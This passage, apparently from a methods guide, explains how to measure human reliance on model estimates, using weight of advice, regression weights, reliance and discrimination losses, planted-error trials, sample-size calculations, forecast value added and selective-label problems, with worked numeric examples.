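For A this is (48 − 30) ÷ (54 − 30) = 18/24 = 0.75. It is 0.5 for B, 0.75 for C and 1 for D, and undefined for E, where the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. The four defined values average 0.75, so the reviewer moved, on average, three quarters of the way from their own estimate to the model's. That looks reasonable for someone whose own estimates are off by 15.6 on average, compared with 10.2 for the model's.

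### Did the changes help?

None of the measures so far uses the true percentile. With it, an organisation can compare the final estimates with each alternative. The reviewer's final error of 10.4 is a third lower than the 15.6 for the first estimates, and slightly higher than the model's 10.2. So the model helped the reviewer, but the reviewer did not help the model, the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found where models are better than people. The comparison with the model can be put as a proportion:

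share of the model's error removed = (model's average error − final average error) ÷ model's average error

Here the share of the model's error removed is (10.2 − 10.4) ÷ 10.2, or −2 per cent. An analyst should calculate it from the two averages, not by averaging the shares for each student. Those shares are 50 per cent for A, −200 per cent for B, 16 per cent for C and zero for the others. They average −27 per cent only because the model's error on B was so small. The share is undefined for any student the model gets exactly right.

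A net figure close to zero can mean that people did nothing or that good and bad changes cancelled out. Two of the reviewer's three changes were corrections, which reduced the error by 2 percentile points for A and 5 for C. The third increased the error for B by 8. Reporting the 7 points removed and the 8 points added separately shows that this reviewer can improve some estimates but offsets the gain by worsening another. Counting successes would be misleading, because two good changes out of three suggests a useful reviewer even though total error rose by 1 point.

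Averaging the errors with their signs would be misleading here, as it was for the four students at the start. In the jar experiment, people's first answers were on average 20.2 per cent too low, and their answers after the advice were only 5.6 per cent too low. But the average size of the error did not improve (45.7 per cent before the advice and 47.0 per cent after), which is unsurprising because Bo and colleagues deliberately gave poor advice as often as good.

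The first estimate is also an imperfect measure of how well a person would do alone. In Green and Chen's experiment, seeing the model's scores on earlier cases improved people's first estimates, so comparing first with final estimates there understates the model's contribution. A second look at a case may improve an answer even without advice, which would make the comparison overstate the model's contribution. In the first part of the city-manager game, the average error fell from 69.4 before the advice to 45.6 after it. Liu and Sinchaisri do not credit all of that drop to the advice, because they had no group that revised without it.

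### What an average of 0.75 can hide

The model made one serious error among the five students, on C. The reviewer's first estimate for C was 20 percentiles closer to the truth than the model's, but the reviewer then moved 15 points towards the model, leaving a final error of 27. The weight of advice for C is 0.75, exactly the average. Sele and Chugunova likewise found that people did not change the model's large errors more than its small ones.

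Other reviewers could have the same average weight but very different results. Suppose two of them start from the same first estimates, and each accepts the model's number for three of the first four students and keeps their own for the other one.

| Reviewer | Weight of advice on A, B, C, D | Average weight | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 10.4 |
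| Overrules the model only on C | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 6.2 |
| Overrules the model only on A | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 13.4 |

Always taking the better of the first estimate and the model's gives an error of 6.2. No single weight applied to every student comes close. The best constant weight (0.83) gives 9.8, copying the model gives 10.2, and a constant weight of 0.75 gives 10.35. In this example, choosing which estimate to doubt matters far more than the average weight. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticizes researchers more generally for often treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing.

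### Where the ratio itself goes wrong

Weight of advice is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the model's. It divides by the gap between the two, so a small revision can produce a large ratio. Someone who first estimates 60, sees the model's 62 and settles on 65 has a weight of 2.5. In the jar experiment, one answer went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, perhaps because of a typing mistake, which gives a weight of −69.3. If the other 99 people in a group of 100 all had a weight of 0.6, that one answer would lower the group's average to −0.10.

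Researchers usually discard or clip weights that are extreme or fall outside the range 0 to 1. Bo and colleagues dropped weights beyond 5 in either direction. Others set everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1, which keeps the average between 0 and 1 but can bias it. If two people ignore the advice but happen to change their answers slightly, one towards the advice and one away from it, their weights might be 0.2 and −0.2. The true average is 0, but clipping raises it to 0.1, so random variation looks like reliance. Clipping also hides people who moved away from the model on purpose. A reviewer who sees an estimate of 80, realises from the model's explanation that it has counted something twice, and lowers their own number from 70 to 60 has a weight of −1. Clipping changes this to 0, the same weight as someone who ignored the model.

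Another problem is that the weight depends on how far the advice was from the person's initial estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave advice less weight both when it was very near their own estimate and when it was far away. When it was near, they were much more likely to keep their original number. The number of points they moved kept rising as the advice got further away. For example, a person might move 0 points when the advice is 2 away, 6 when it is 12 away and 12 when it is 40 away. The weights are then 0, 0.5 and 0.3, so the weight falls between the last two cases even though the person moves further.

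This can distort comparisons of two models or two screens by weight of advice. If a new model's estimates happen to fall closer to what staff already think, the average weight could drop even though staff trust the new model no less than the old one. People may also have used the advice when the weight is zero. Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to people's own estimates raised their confidence in their final answer, even when they didn't change their estimate.

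The average can also fail to match how any one person uses advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and modelled each answer as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied a lot between studies and people, and in some studies more people declined than compromised. In the jar experiment, about a fifth of answers did not move towards the advice, a third adopted it almost exactly, and the rest fell in between.

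The mix affects accuracy too. In the earlier calculation with a correlation of 0.5, going halfway to the model every time gave a spread of 20.9. If half the people copy the model and half ignore it, the average weight is still 0.5 but the spread is 24.3. A histogram of the weights is easy to make and would distinguish the two cases.

### Estimating the weight by regression

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose to estimate the weight with a statistical model in place of the ratio. Their objection to the ratio is that it mixes the thing to be explained, the final estimate, with the things that explain it, the first estimate and the advice. An earlier conference poster, Rebholz (2023), sets out the alternative in one line:

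final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × first estimate + error

The weight w is an average plus an adjustment for each person and each task, plus the effect of anything else the researcher wants to test, such as whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. A model with this structure is called a mixed-effects model. Its error term absorbs small random variation that the ratio would turn into an extreme value.

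In the simplest version everybody has the same w, and the best estimate of it is

w = sum of (gap × movement) ÷ sum of (gap²)

where the gap is the model's estimate minus the first estimate, and the movement is the final estimate minus the first. For the five students the gaps are 24, 16, 20, 15 and 0, and the movements are 18, 8, 15, 15 and 0. The sums are 1,085 and 1,457, so w is 0.74. Student E adds nothing to either sum, so no special rule is needed for it.

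The extreme jar answer also distorts the regression less. Suppose the other 99 people each saw advice 200 beans away from their first guess and moved 60 per cent of the way. The average ratio is −0.10, as before, while the regression gives 0.54. That is still too low, so an analyst should check such an answer and not rely on the regression to correct for it.

Rebholz used the full model to reanalyse several published experiments. The original findings held up in the experiment by Logg and colleagues with national-security professionals. Another experiment gave people three pieces of advice at once, so the ratio cannot separate how much each piece moved their estimate. Rebholz found no evidence that people weighted the three differently, and the distance between the advice and the first estimate explained the apparent differences between conditions.

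The method can also test what makes people revise their judgments. Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024), in *Time for an Update*, asked 297 people how likely 20 psychological hypotheses were to be true, before and after they saw invented study results. One part of their model predicted the new belief from the old belief and the evidence, and the other predicted how much weight the evidence got. People who rated their own expertise higher gave the evidence less weight, and people gave it more weight when there were more studies.

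Regression also has weaknesses. It weights each case by the square of the gap, so a case with a gap of 40 counts 400 times as much as one with a gap of 2, and a few far-off estimates can determine the result. Estimating a separate adjustment for each person requires many cases per person. An average weight still hides a mix of people who copy the model and people who ignore it, unless the analyst looks at the individual weights.

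### One dataset, two answers

The city-manager game shows how much the choice of method can matter. In some rounds, participants made a forecast, saw advice from a single source, and revised their forecast. The labels on the sources varied, but Liu and Sinchaisri had set all the numbers in advance. They then summarised the same rounds in two ways.

| Label on the advice | Weight by regression | Average weight of advice |
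|---|---|---|
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| The city's own AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People relied on the city's AI system most according to a simple regression with one weight for everybody, but least according to average weight of advice.

The regression figure is higher than the averages in the table because people went a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own forecast. Those rounds count most in the regression, which weights each round by the square of the distance between the advice and the first forecast. The averages leave out rounds where that distance was less than 5 units and limit the ratios to between 0 and 1, but these rules don't explain the difference. When Liu and Sinchaisri varied both, the average for the personal assistant stayed at 0.41 and the one for the city's system at 0.38 or 0.39.

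Neither ranking is well supported. The 95 per cent interval for the regression weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79 for the city's system and from 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal assistant, and the differences between the average weights could easily be due to chance. The sources also appeared on different tasks, always in the same order. An organisation that had calculated only one column might well have concluded with confidence that its staff preferred one system.

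The average weight describes a typical case, and the regression weight describes the cases where the model and the person disagreed most. An organisation worried about large errors should care more about the regression weight. It seems best to report both weights and the difference between them, since a wide difference is a finding about when people follow the model.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers have tried to build accuracy into the measure of reliance itself. Appropriate reliance, in its usual definition, means following the model when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. In a study where 46 people sorted fictitious patients into three diseases, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used the common pair of measures:

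relative AI reliance = cases where the person drops a wrong answer for the model's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right answer against the model's wrong one ÷ all cases where the person was right and the model wrong

A person who always makes the right choice scores 1 on both measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used this approach. Another ten used an older approach that compares only the advice with the final answer, and two used one that measures how far the technology dominates the person. All three approaches work only when every answer is either right or wrong.

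All five of the model's estimates for the students miss, so by a strict reading the reviewer should have rejected every one. The analyst has to decide how close is close enough, and the five students give a different verdict each time:

| An estimate counts as right if it is within | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentiles | Undefined | Undefined |
| 4 percentiles | 0.5 | Undefined |
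| 5 percentiles | 0.67 | Undefined |
| 12 percentiles | 1 | 0 |

The same reviewer follows good advice half the time or every time, depending on a number that somebody chose for convenience.

Bo and colleagues avoid part of the problem by judging the advice against the person's own first estimate, so advice that is far too low still counts as good if the person's guess was even lower. On that definition, the model's estimates for A, B and D were worth following and its estimate for C was not. But Bo and colleagues still need a rule for when a person has followed a number. The reviewer gave the model's estimate for C a weight of 0.75. That counts as following bad advice if following means going more than halfway to the model's number, but as fully resisting it if following means adopting the number exactly, even though the reviewer's final error was 27.

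The definition also doesn't cover A, where the final 48 is closer to the truth than either the 30 or the 54. With numbers, a person can do better than both sources by choosing a value between them. The definition also excludes every case where the person and the model agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on anything. That removes E, where both were wrong by 6. In the jar experiment, excluding cases where the two numbers were roughly the same removed about 11 per cent of the data. For a reviewer who sees only the facts the model uses, shared mistakes may be the most common kind, and the definition never counts them.

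### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the definition on more general grounds. When people with a model do worse than the model alone, it seems they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers classify the cases by the right-or-wrong rule, most of the loss often comes from people accepting the model's mistakes, which suggests they should have followed it less. The contradiction arises because the rule doesn't separate how often people follow the model from whether they follow it in the right cases. The rule also treats cases where the person and the model were about equally likely to be right the same as cases where one was clearly more likely to be right.

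Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and must choose, for each case, between the person's answer and the model's. It works with scores, so it can use the size of a numeric error directly. Written in terms of average error, it needs four quantities:

- the baseline, which is the error from always using whichever source is better overall
- the benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's error when choosing case by case
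- the constrained benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's error if they must follow the model exactly as often as the real person did
- the error that the real person made

The baseline minus the benchmark is the most that combining the two sources by choosing between them could gain. The framework then splits the real person's loss in two:

reliance loss = (constrained benchmark − benchmark) ÷ (baseline − benchmark)

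discrimination loss = (real error − constrained benchmark) ÷ (baseline − benchmark)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the model too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases.

For the five students, the baseline is the model's 10.2 and the hindsight benchmark is 6.2, so the possible gain is 4.0. If we treat the average weight of 0.75 as following the model on three of the four students where the two numbers differed, an ideal decision-maker who also followed it on three of four would overrule it on C and get the same 6.2. The reliance loss is therefore zero, and the discrimination loss is (10.4 − 6.2) ÷ 4.0, or 105 per cent. The reviewer followed the model by exactly the right amount overall but lost slightly more than the whole possible gain by departing from the model on the wrong students.

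Converting the weight to a count is necessary, but it departs from Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance as the probability that a person adopts the model's answer when it differs from their own. Under that definition, the reviewer relied on the model only for D. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the model only once would have an error of 12.4, which is worse than the reviewer's 10.4, so the discrimination loss would be −50 per cent. The framework assumes that people pick one answer or the other, but people who estimate numbers often settle in between.

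Always picking the better of a person's and a model's estimates requires knowing the answers, so a good part of the improvement it appears to offer may be out of reach. If a person's errors average 24.5 percentiles and the model's 17.5, and the errors are independent and follow bell curves, choosing the nearer estimate every time gives an average error of 11.9. The best fixed weighted average of the two, which requires no knowledge of the answers, gives 14.2. The same limit applies to the jar experiment, where always taking the better number would have cut the error from the 47.0 per cent that people achieved to 29.0 per cent.

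Guo and colleagues handle this by calculating two limits. The optimistic limit assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the observed outcomes. For the cautious limit, the analyst groups cases with similar information, finds which source did better on average in each group, and uses separate data to check that the groups aren't too small. For the student task, a group might be students from the poorest fifth of families who plan to get a doctorate. If the model has done badly on such students and C is one of them, it would be fair to expect a reviewer to doubt the model's estimate of 62.

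The framework has been applied to three published experiments. In one, where people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the model was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers. A better screen design therefore could not have made people and the model together much more accurate than the model alone. An organisation can run the same check on its past cases before it pays for a review team.

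In another study, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school entrance test with an AI's help. They did better than people or the AI did alone, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that they followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, telling people to trust the AI less would have helped very little.

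The third study is closest to numeric estimation. People gave a probability that a defendant would be rearrested and a yes-or-no prediction. Those who had the model's help did better than people working alone on the probabilities, but about the same on the yes-or-no predictions. Whether the model appears to help a person can therefore depend on which answer the organisation records.

Separating the two losses is useful because they have different remedies. If reliance loss is larger, it makes sense to tell people how accurate the model is overall, or to tighten or loosen the limit on changes. If discrimination loss is larger, as with the five students, people need help with individual cases, such as a flag on unusual ones or a record of where the model fails.

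### Why questionnaires don't replace behaviour

Asking people how much they trust the model is easier than measuring how much they rely on it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included questions about things like trust, confidence and usefulness. But trust is an attitude rather than an action, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that its relationship with reliance is not linear. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A clerk who distrusts the credit model may still accept its number because there are 200 files left, while a colleague who trusts it may overrule it on a file where they know the borrower.

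Attitudes predict behaviour to some degree. In the study of beliefs about psychology, people who expressed more trust in psychological science gave its results more weight. But trust was linked to how far people moved towards an estimate, so a trust score doesn't show whether a reviewer moved towards a good estimate or a bad one. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the simple formula reported more confidence in the model but followed it no more closely.

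Self-reported confidence can be a misleading measure of how well people use advice. In some of the conditions that Bo and colleagues tested, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had chosen well.

Questionnaires help explain why people behave as they do. If planners overrule a forecast every Monday, a planner can explain that the weekend sales data arrive late, which can't be learned from the figures alone. Organisations are most tempted to rely only on surveys when outcomes take years, as with loan defaults. They can still store the model's estimates, the final estimates and any first estimates they collect, then calculate the errors when the outcomes are known.

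## Testing a design and watching it in use

An organisation can apply these measures in a trial, before staff depend on a new arrangement, and later to the records of their daily work. The trial is usually the better chance to see what staff would do without the model, because once everyone has it, nobody records what they would have done otherwise.

### Groups, cases and true values

A trial of a new review screen needs four sets of results on the same past cases:

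| Results for | How to get them | What the comparison with the new screen is for |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Staff estimate from the file and never see the model's number | Whether the screen helps staff at all |
| Model alone | An analyst calculates the error from the records | Whether staff add anything to the model |
| Delegation | Staff accept the model's number unchanged or, if the job allows it, refuse it and estimate alone | Which arrangement has the lower error once refusals count |
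| New screen | Staff see the model's number as they would in the job | – |

The second and third rows differ only if staff may refuse the model. An organisation that already has a review screen should test that one too, or it will attribute the old screen's benefits to the new one.

Each group of reviewers must get the same cases because difficulty varies so much from case to case. If one group gets a case that the model misses by 40 percentiles instead of one it misses by 10, that group's average error over 20 cases rises by 1.5 percentiles. That is more than double the increase in error that people's changes caused in the Zurich experiment.

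The true values have to come from somewhere other than the model. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, first unaided and then with a language model's scores in view. The average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the researcher who settled the "true" scores had read the model's comments. When Dong and colleagues used the experts' unaided scores as the standard instead, the improvement shrank from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10. They also had no group that scored the videos a second time without help, so practice may explain part of the remaining improvement.

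The reviewers in a test should be the people who will do the job. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay people or online workers. These participants can show whether a screen is confusing, but they lack a loan officer's knowledge of local employers.

### Paying for accuracy

Staff have reasons to get an estimate right that trial participants lack, so a trial usually needs a bonus. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment and 52 a bonus, usually without explaining how the researchers chose the amount. Only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results, and only five how the researchers explained the payment to participants. The few studies that varied the stakes had mixed results. In one, rewards affected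 how much people over-relied on the AI, while in another the amount at stake made no difference to their trust in a model.

Kaur and colleagues recommend deciding which behaviour the payment should encourage before setting the base pay and the form of any bonus. They quote a scheme from an experiment on students' percentiles that shows why. It paid 50 cents for an estimate within 5 percentiles of the truth and 10 cents less for each further 5, so an estimate that missed by more than 25 earned nothing. If the model misses by 45, a reviewer who cuts the error to 26 earns no more than one who accepts the model's estimate, while a reviewer who cuts another error from 9 to 4 earns an extra 10 cents. If the trial is meant to find out whether people catch large errors, the bonus should reach zero only beyond the largest error in the set.

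A bonus can also make reviewing look more careful in the trial than it will be on the job, for example when the trial pays only for accuracy but the job rewards staff for the number of files they finish.

### Planting errors

Suppose the model is badly wrong on 1 case in 50. The chance that 20 random cases include no such error is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. A reviewer would need 149 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If everybody reviews the same 20 cases, adding reviewers doesn't lower the 67 per cent chance that the trial tests nobody on a bad estimate.

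So the organisers have to plant errors. Dong and colleagues replaced some of the model's scores with ones at least two points away, some too generous and some too harsh, changing at most three of the ten scores for each video. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention the planted scores. Afterwards they discarded 8 of the 34 planted scores, leaving 26, because the experts disagreed about the right score or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video.

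The experts marked their disagreement with 44 per cent of the planted scores, and with 10 per cent of scores that were about right. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. They changed their own scores about as rarely after a planted error (21 per cent of the time) as after a correct score (17 per cent). Keeping their own score was often the right response, because they had already scored the video themselves. But where the model's number stands unless somebody changes it, a reviewer who notices an error and does nothing lets it through. A trial should therefore record the final estimate as well as whether the reviewer had doubts.

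Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a test of automatic checks, not human reviewers, on a program that turns questions into database queries. The checks stopped 70 to 100 per cent of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7 per cent of the program's own wrong answers. They also stopped between a third and two fifths of a sample of correct answers, so they barely distinguished these from real errors.

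It is therefore better to plant the model's own worst errors from past years. Dong and colleagues left out the errors that nobody could have spotted from the file. This is a fair test of whether reviewers pay attention, but it exaggerates the share of real errors they would catch.

Before judging the design, the analyst also has to correct for the trial having a larger share of bad estimates than the job. In an invented trial, 4 of the 20 estimates are badly wrong. Reviewers cut the error on each of those by 10 percentiles on average and add 0.6 to each of the other 16, so the average error falls by 1.5. In the job, only 1 estimate in 50 is bad. The same behaviour there removes 10 percentiles of error from the bad estimate but adds a total of 29.4 across the other 49, so the average error rises by 0.4.

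### When reviewers start to expect errors

People look harder for errors when they meet them often. In experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, the share of targets that people miss can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent just because targets become rare (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). Reviewers may therefore be more alert in a trial where a fifth of the estimates are wrong than in a job where 2 per cent are.

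The clearest evidence that test cases have this effect comes from a classification task. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment on a platform where users label medical images. The 290 participants sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. A third of the pictures were test images, and participants saw the right answer immediately after judging each one. In every group, 20 per cent of the remaining pictures were cancerous. When 50 per cent of the test images were cancerous instead of 20 per cent, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other pictures but raised more false alarms. In a trial of numeric estimates, the equivalent would be more corrections of bad estimates and more needless changes to good ones.

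Planted errors can also discourage people from using the model. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for producing diagrams and made it fail 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool.

No trial that plants errors can entirely avoid making reviewers suspicious, but its organisers can limit and measure the effect. They can run more sessions with one or two planted errors in each, and place the first error after a run of ordinary cases. If reviewers change more of the ordinary estimates after that error than before, it has probably made them suspicious. In that case, each reviewer's response to the first error they meet is the best guide to how they would respond on the job.

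### How many people a trial needs

Most trials are too small to detect the effect of changing the interface. When Bohlen and colleagues tested 280 people, graphs of the model's workings seemed to cut the error by 7 bikes. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

A standard approximation shows where such numbers come from. To compare the average errors of two groups,

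people per group = 2 × (a + b)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of individual results. The number a depends on how strict the test is, and b on how sure the organisers want to be of detecting a real difference. For a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level and a 95 per cent chance of detection, a and b are both 1.645. The difference of 7 bikes, with a spread of 48, makes d about 0.15. This gives 962 people per group, or 1,924 in all, close to the roughly 2,000 that Bohlen and colleagues give for their simplest comparison. With 280 people, the chance of detecting the effect was only a little over one in three.

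Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. An organisation should decide beforehand what difference would be worth the cost of the new screen. If a difference of 7 bikes an hour wouldn't change anybody's plans, the organisation doesn't need to recruit 1,289 people to find out whether the effect is real.

A team of 30 can still learn something if each person uses both screens on different cases, half starting with the old one and half with the new one. This removes the differences between people, which make up much of the spread. If a person's average errors on the two screens have a correlation of 0.8, the number of people needed falls from 1,924 to about 190. However, people carry what they learned on the first screen over to the second. Adding people also doesn't make up for having few cases, such as the 20 students in the Zurich experiment.

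### When people meet the model every day

Even a large trial may mislead if it lasts one session. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it. They propose measuring four effects, illustrated below with invented average errors from the tenth week of a trial.

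| Reviewers | Average error in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Have never had the model | 24 |
| Get it for the first time this week | 19 |
| Have had it since week 1 | 21 |
| Had it until last week and now work without it | 26 |

The immediate effect is the improvement on first use, from 24 to 19. The habituation effect is the change after ten weeks of use among people who still have the model, here a worsening of 2 points, from 19 to 21. These two effects add up to the global effect, an improvement of 3. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the model and people who never had it. Here the rise from 24 to 26 means that reviewers have become worse at working alone. A single-session trial would have measured only the immediate improvement of 5.

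When a model helps less over time, reviewers may be copying it too readily, or they may have tired of it and stopped looking. The averages are the same in either case, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing staff to find out which. As remedies, they suggest regular retraining, or showing the model's output only when it is most likely to help. If the model does harm at first and the harm fades, they recommend that staff practice on realistic cases before using it on real ones.

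To measure all four effects, the organisers assign reviewers to schedules at random. Some reviewers always have the model, some never do, some get it partway through and some lose it partway through. With five periods there are ten possible schedules, so the trial needs at least ten reviewers and in practice many more. A simpler trial shows or hides the model at random for each case, but it underestimates habits because nobody uses the model all the time. In one simulation, in which reviewers gradually came to copy the model, the trial with schedules needed about 175 reviewers to estimate the global effect more accurately than the simpler trial if the habit was strong, and about 3,700 if it was weak.

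Wang and Baiocchi wrote their recommendations for yes-or-no decisions and a model that doesn't change, but the four definitions also apply to numeric estimates because they are only differences between averages. A department with a dozen reviewers can't run the full design, but once a month it could have everyone estimate a few cases without the model. If their errors rose steadily on cases of similar difficulty, that would be a warning that people are losing skill.

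### What to keep in the log

After the launch, the organisation depends on its own records. For each estimate, it should keep:

- the model's original number, with the version of the model and of the data behind it
- the reviewer's change, with its sign (such as −12), and the final number
- the reason for the change
- who made it, when, and how long the file was open
- the outcome, and the date it became known

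Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, set out a similar log for medicine sales. They point out that without one, a later evaluation may attribute a person's adjustment to the model. Their design also separates the date of an event from the date when it reached the forecasting system. If somebody corrects a March invoice in May, the April forecast can't have used the correction, and an analyst who forgets this will judge the forecast against information that wasn't available when it was made. The design comes from a company and has no results from real use.

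A short list of reasons to choose from works better than a blank text box, as long as it separates "I know something that isn't in the data" from "the number looks wrong". Anyone who picks the first should have to write a few words about what they know.

### Forecast value added

With these records, an analyst can calculate how much each change helped:

forecast value added = the model's error − the error after the change

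If the model forecasts 200 units, a planner raises this to 240 and the shop sells 230, the error falls from 30 to 10 and the value added is 20. A negative figure means that the change did harm. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts this way and found that the benefit of changes varied between datasets. It can also vary within one company, so a single overall figure is not very informative. In an invented quarter with 200 forecasts, the totals by size and direction are:

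| Change by the planner | Forecasts | Model's average error | Average error after | Total value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by more than 20 units | 20 | 30 | 36 | −120 |
| Raised by 20 or less | 60 | 14 | 15 | −60 |
| None | 75 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Lowered by 20 or less | 30 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Lowered by more than 20 | 15 | 38 | 22 | +240 |

The planners removed a net 60 units of error, or 0.3 per forecast, which a manager might report as a modest success. All of that gain came from 15 large downward changes. Without the 80 upward changes, the gain would have been 1.2 per forecast. The pattern is invented but plausible, since Fildes and colleagues found upward changes much less likely to help than downward ones.

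The obvious response is to ask for evidence before anyone raises a forecast, but not before they lower one. The manager should test this rule on the next quarter's figures, because a rule chosen to fit one quarter always looks good on that quarter. Fifteen forecasts are also few, and one cancelled promotion might account for half of them.

### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

Value added can be calculated only where the outcome is known, and sometimes the estimate determines whether the outcome is ever known. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court.

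In an invented example, a bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 10 per cent, and its model gives each of 200 applicants an 8 per cent chance. A loan officer who has spoken to them all raises 100 of the estimates to 15 per cent, so the bank refuses those applicants. Suppose 12 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 5 of the 100 who get loans do. The default rate across all 200 would have been 8.5 per cent, so the model was nearly right on average, and the officer correctly identified the riskier half.

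The bank sees only the 5 defaults among the 100 loans it made. On that record, the model looks too pessimistic, and the officer's 100 changes can't be scored. Changes that lower an estimate lead to loans, whose outcomes the bank can see, so the officer's record covers only the risks they took. If an analyst refits the model to the loans the bank made, it will estimate a default rate of about 5 per cent for all such applicants. If the bank then removed the officer, it would lend to everybody in this group, expecting 5 per cent to default, and 8.5 per cent would.

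Doctors have long known about a similar problem, which arises because hospitals give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work showing that checking a model only on these patients can substantially bias estimates of how well it will work for everyone.

An analyst can correct for the missing outcomes if the decisions depended only on recorded facts and the bank accepted some applicants of every type. The refused applicants then resemble accepted ones with the same records. The correction fails if the officer used something that isn't on file, such as information from the phone calls, which are the whole reason for having an officer in the example. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same complication about judges.

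The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the bank would otherwise refuse, perhaps with a low limit on the loan. A bank can afford this, but a child-protection service can't leave reports of abuse uninvestigated to see what happens. Where random approval is unacceptable, the analyst should at least report the range of possible results. Among the 200 applicants, the true default rate could be anywhere from 2.5 per cent, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 52.5 per cent, if all of them would have.

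Sales records have a milder version of the problem. Suppose the model forecasts 100 units, a planner raises this to 140, and the shop stocks 110 and sells out. The log then shows an error of 10 for the model and 30 for the planner, although customers might have bought 140. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend marking such days in the data. An analyst can then leave them out of the value-added calculation or report them separately.

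### Signs of trouble and what to alter

Rubber-stamping and needless changes are opposite problems, and both appear in the log. A low rate of changes isn't enough to show rubber-stamping, because reviewers with no information of their own should leave most estimates alone. The first three signs below suggest rubber-stamping, and the others suggest needless changes.

| Sign in the log | What to alter |
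|---|---|
| Reviewers approve flagged and ordinary estimates equally fast | Send them fewer cases, chosen because the model is weak there, and delegate the rest |
| They approve errors that were visible in the file | Train them on those files, and ask for a first estimate on a random tenth of cases |
| They change fewer estimates each month although the model's error is no lower | Interview them to find out whether they trust the model too much or have given up on it |
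| Many small changes have a value added near zero | Stop treating changes as proof of diligence, and let people approve with one click |
| Most changes go one way and do harm | Show people their record by direction, and check that they and the model are estimating the same quantity |
| The same reason keeps recurring | Give that information to the model |

Planting errors in live work can expose rubber-stamping sooner than waiting for real errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airport security already does this. Software projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag and notifies screeners as soon as they spot it. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training.

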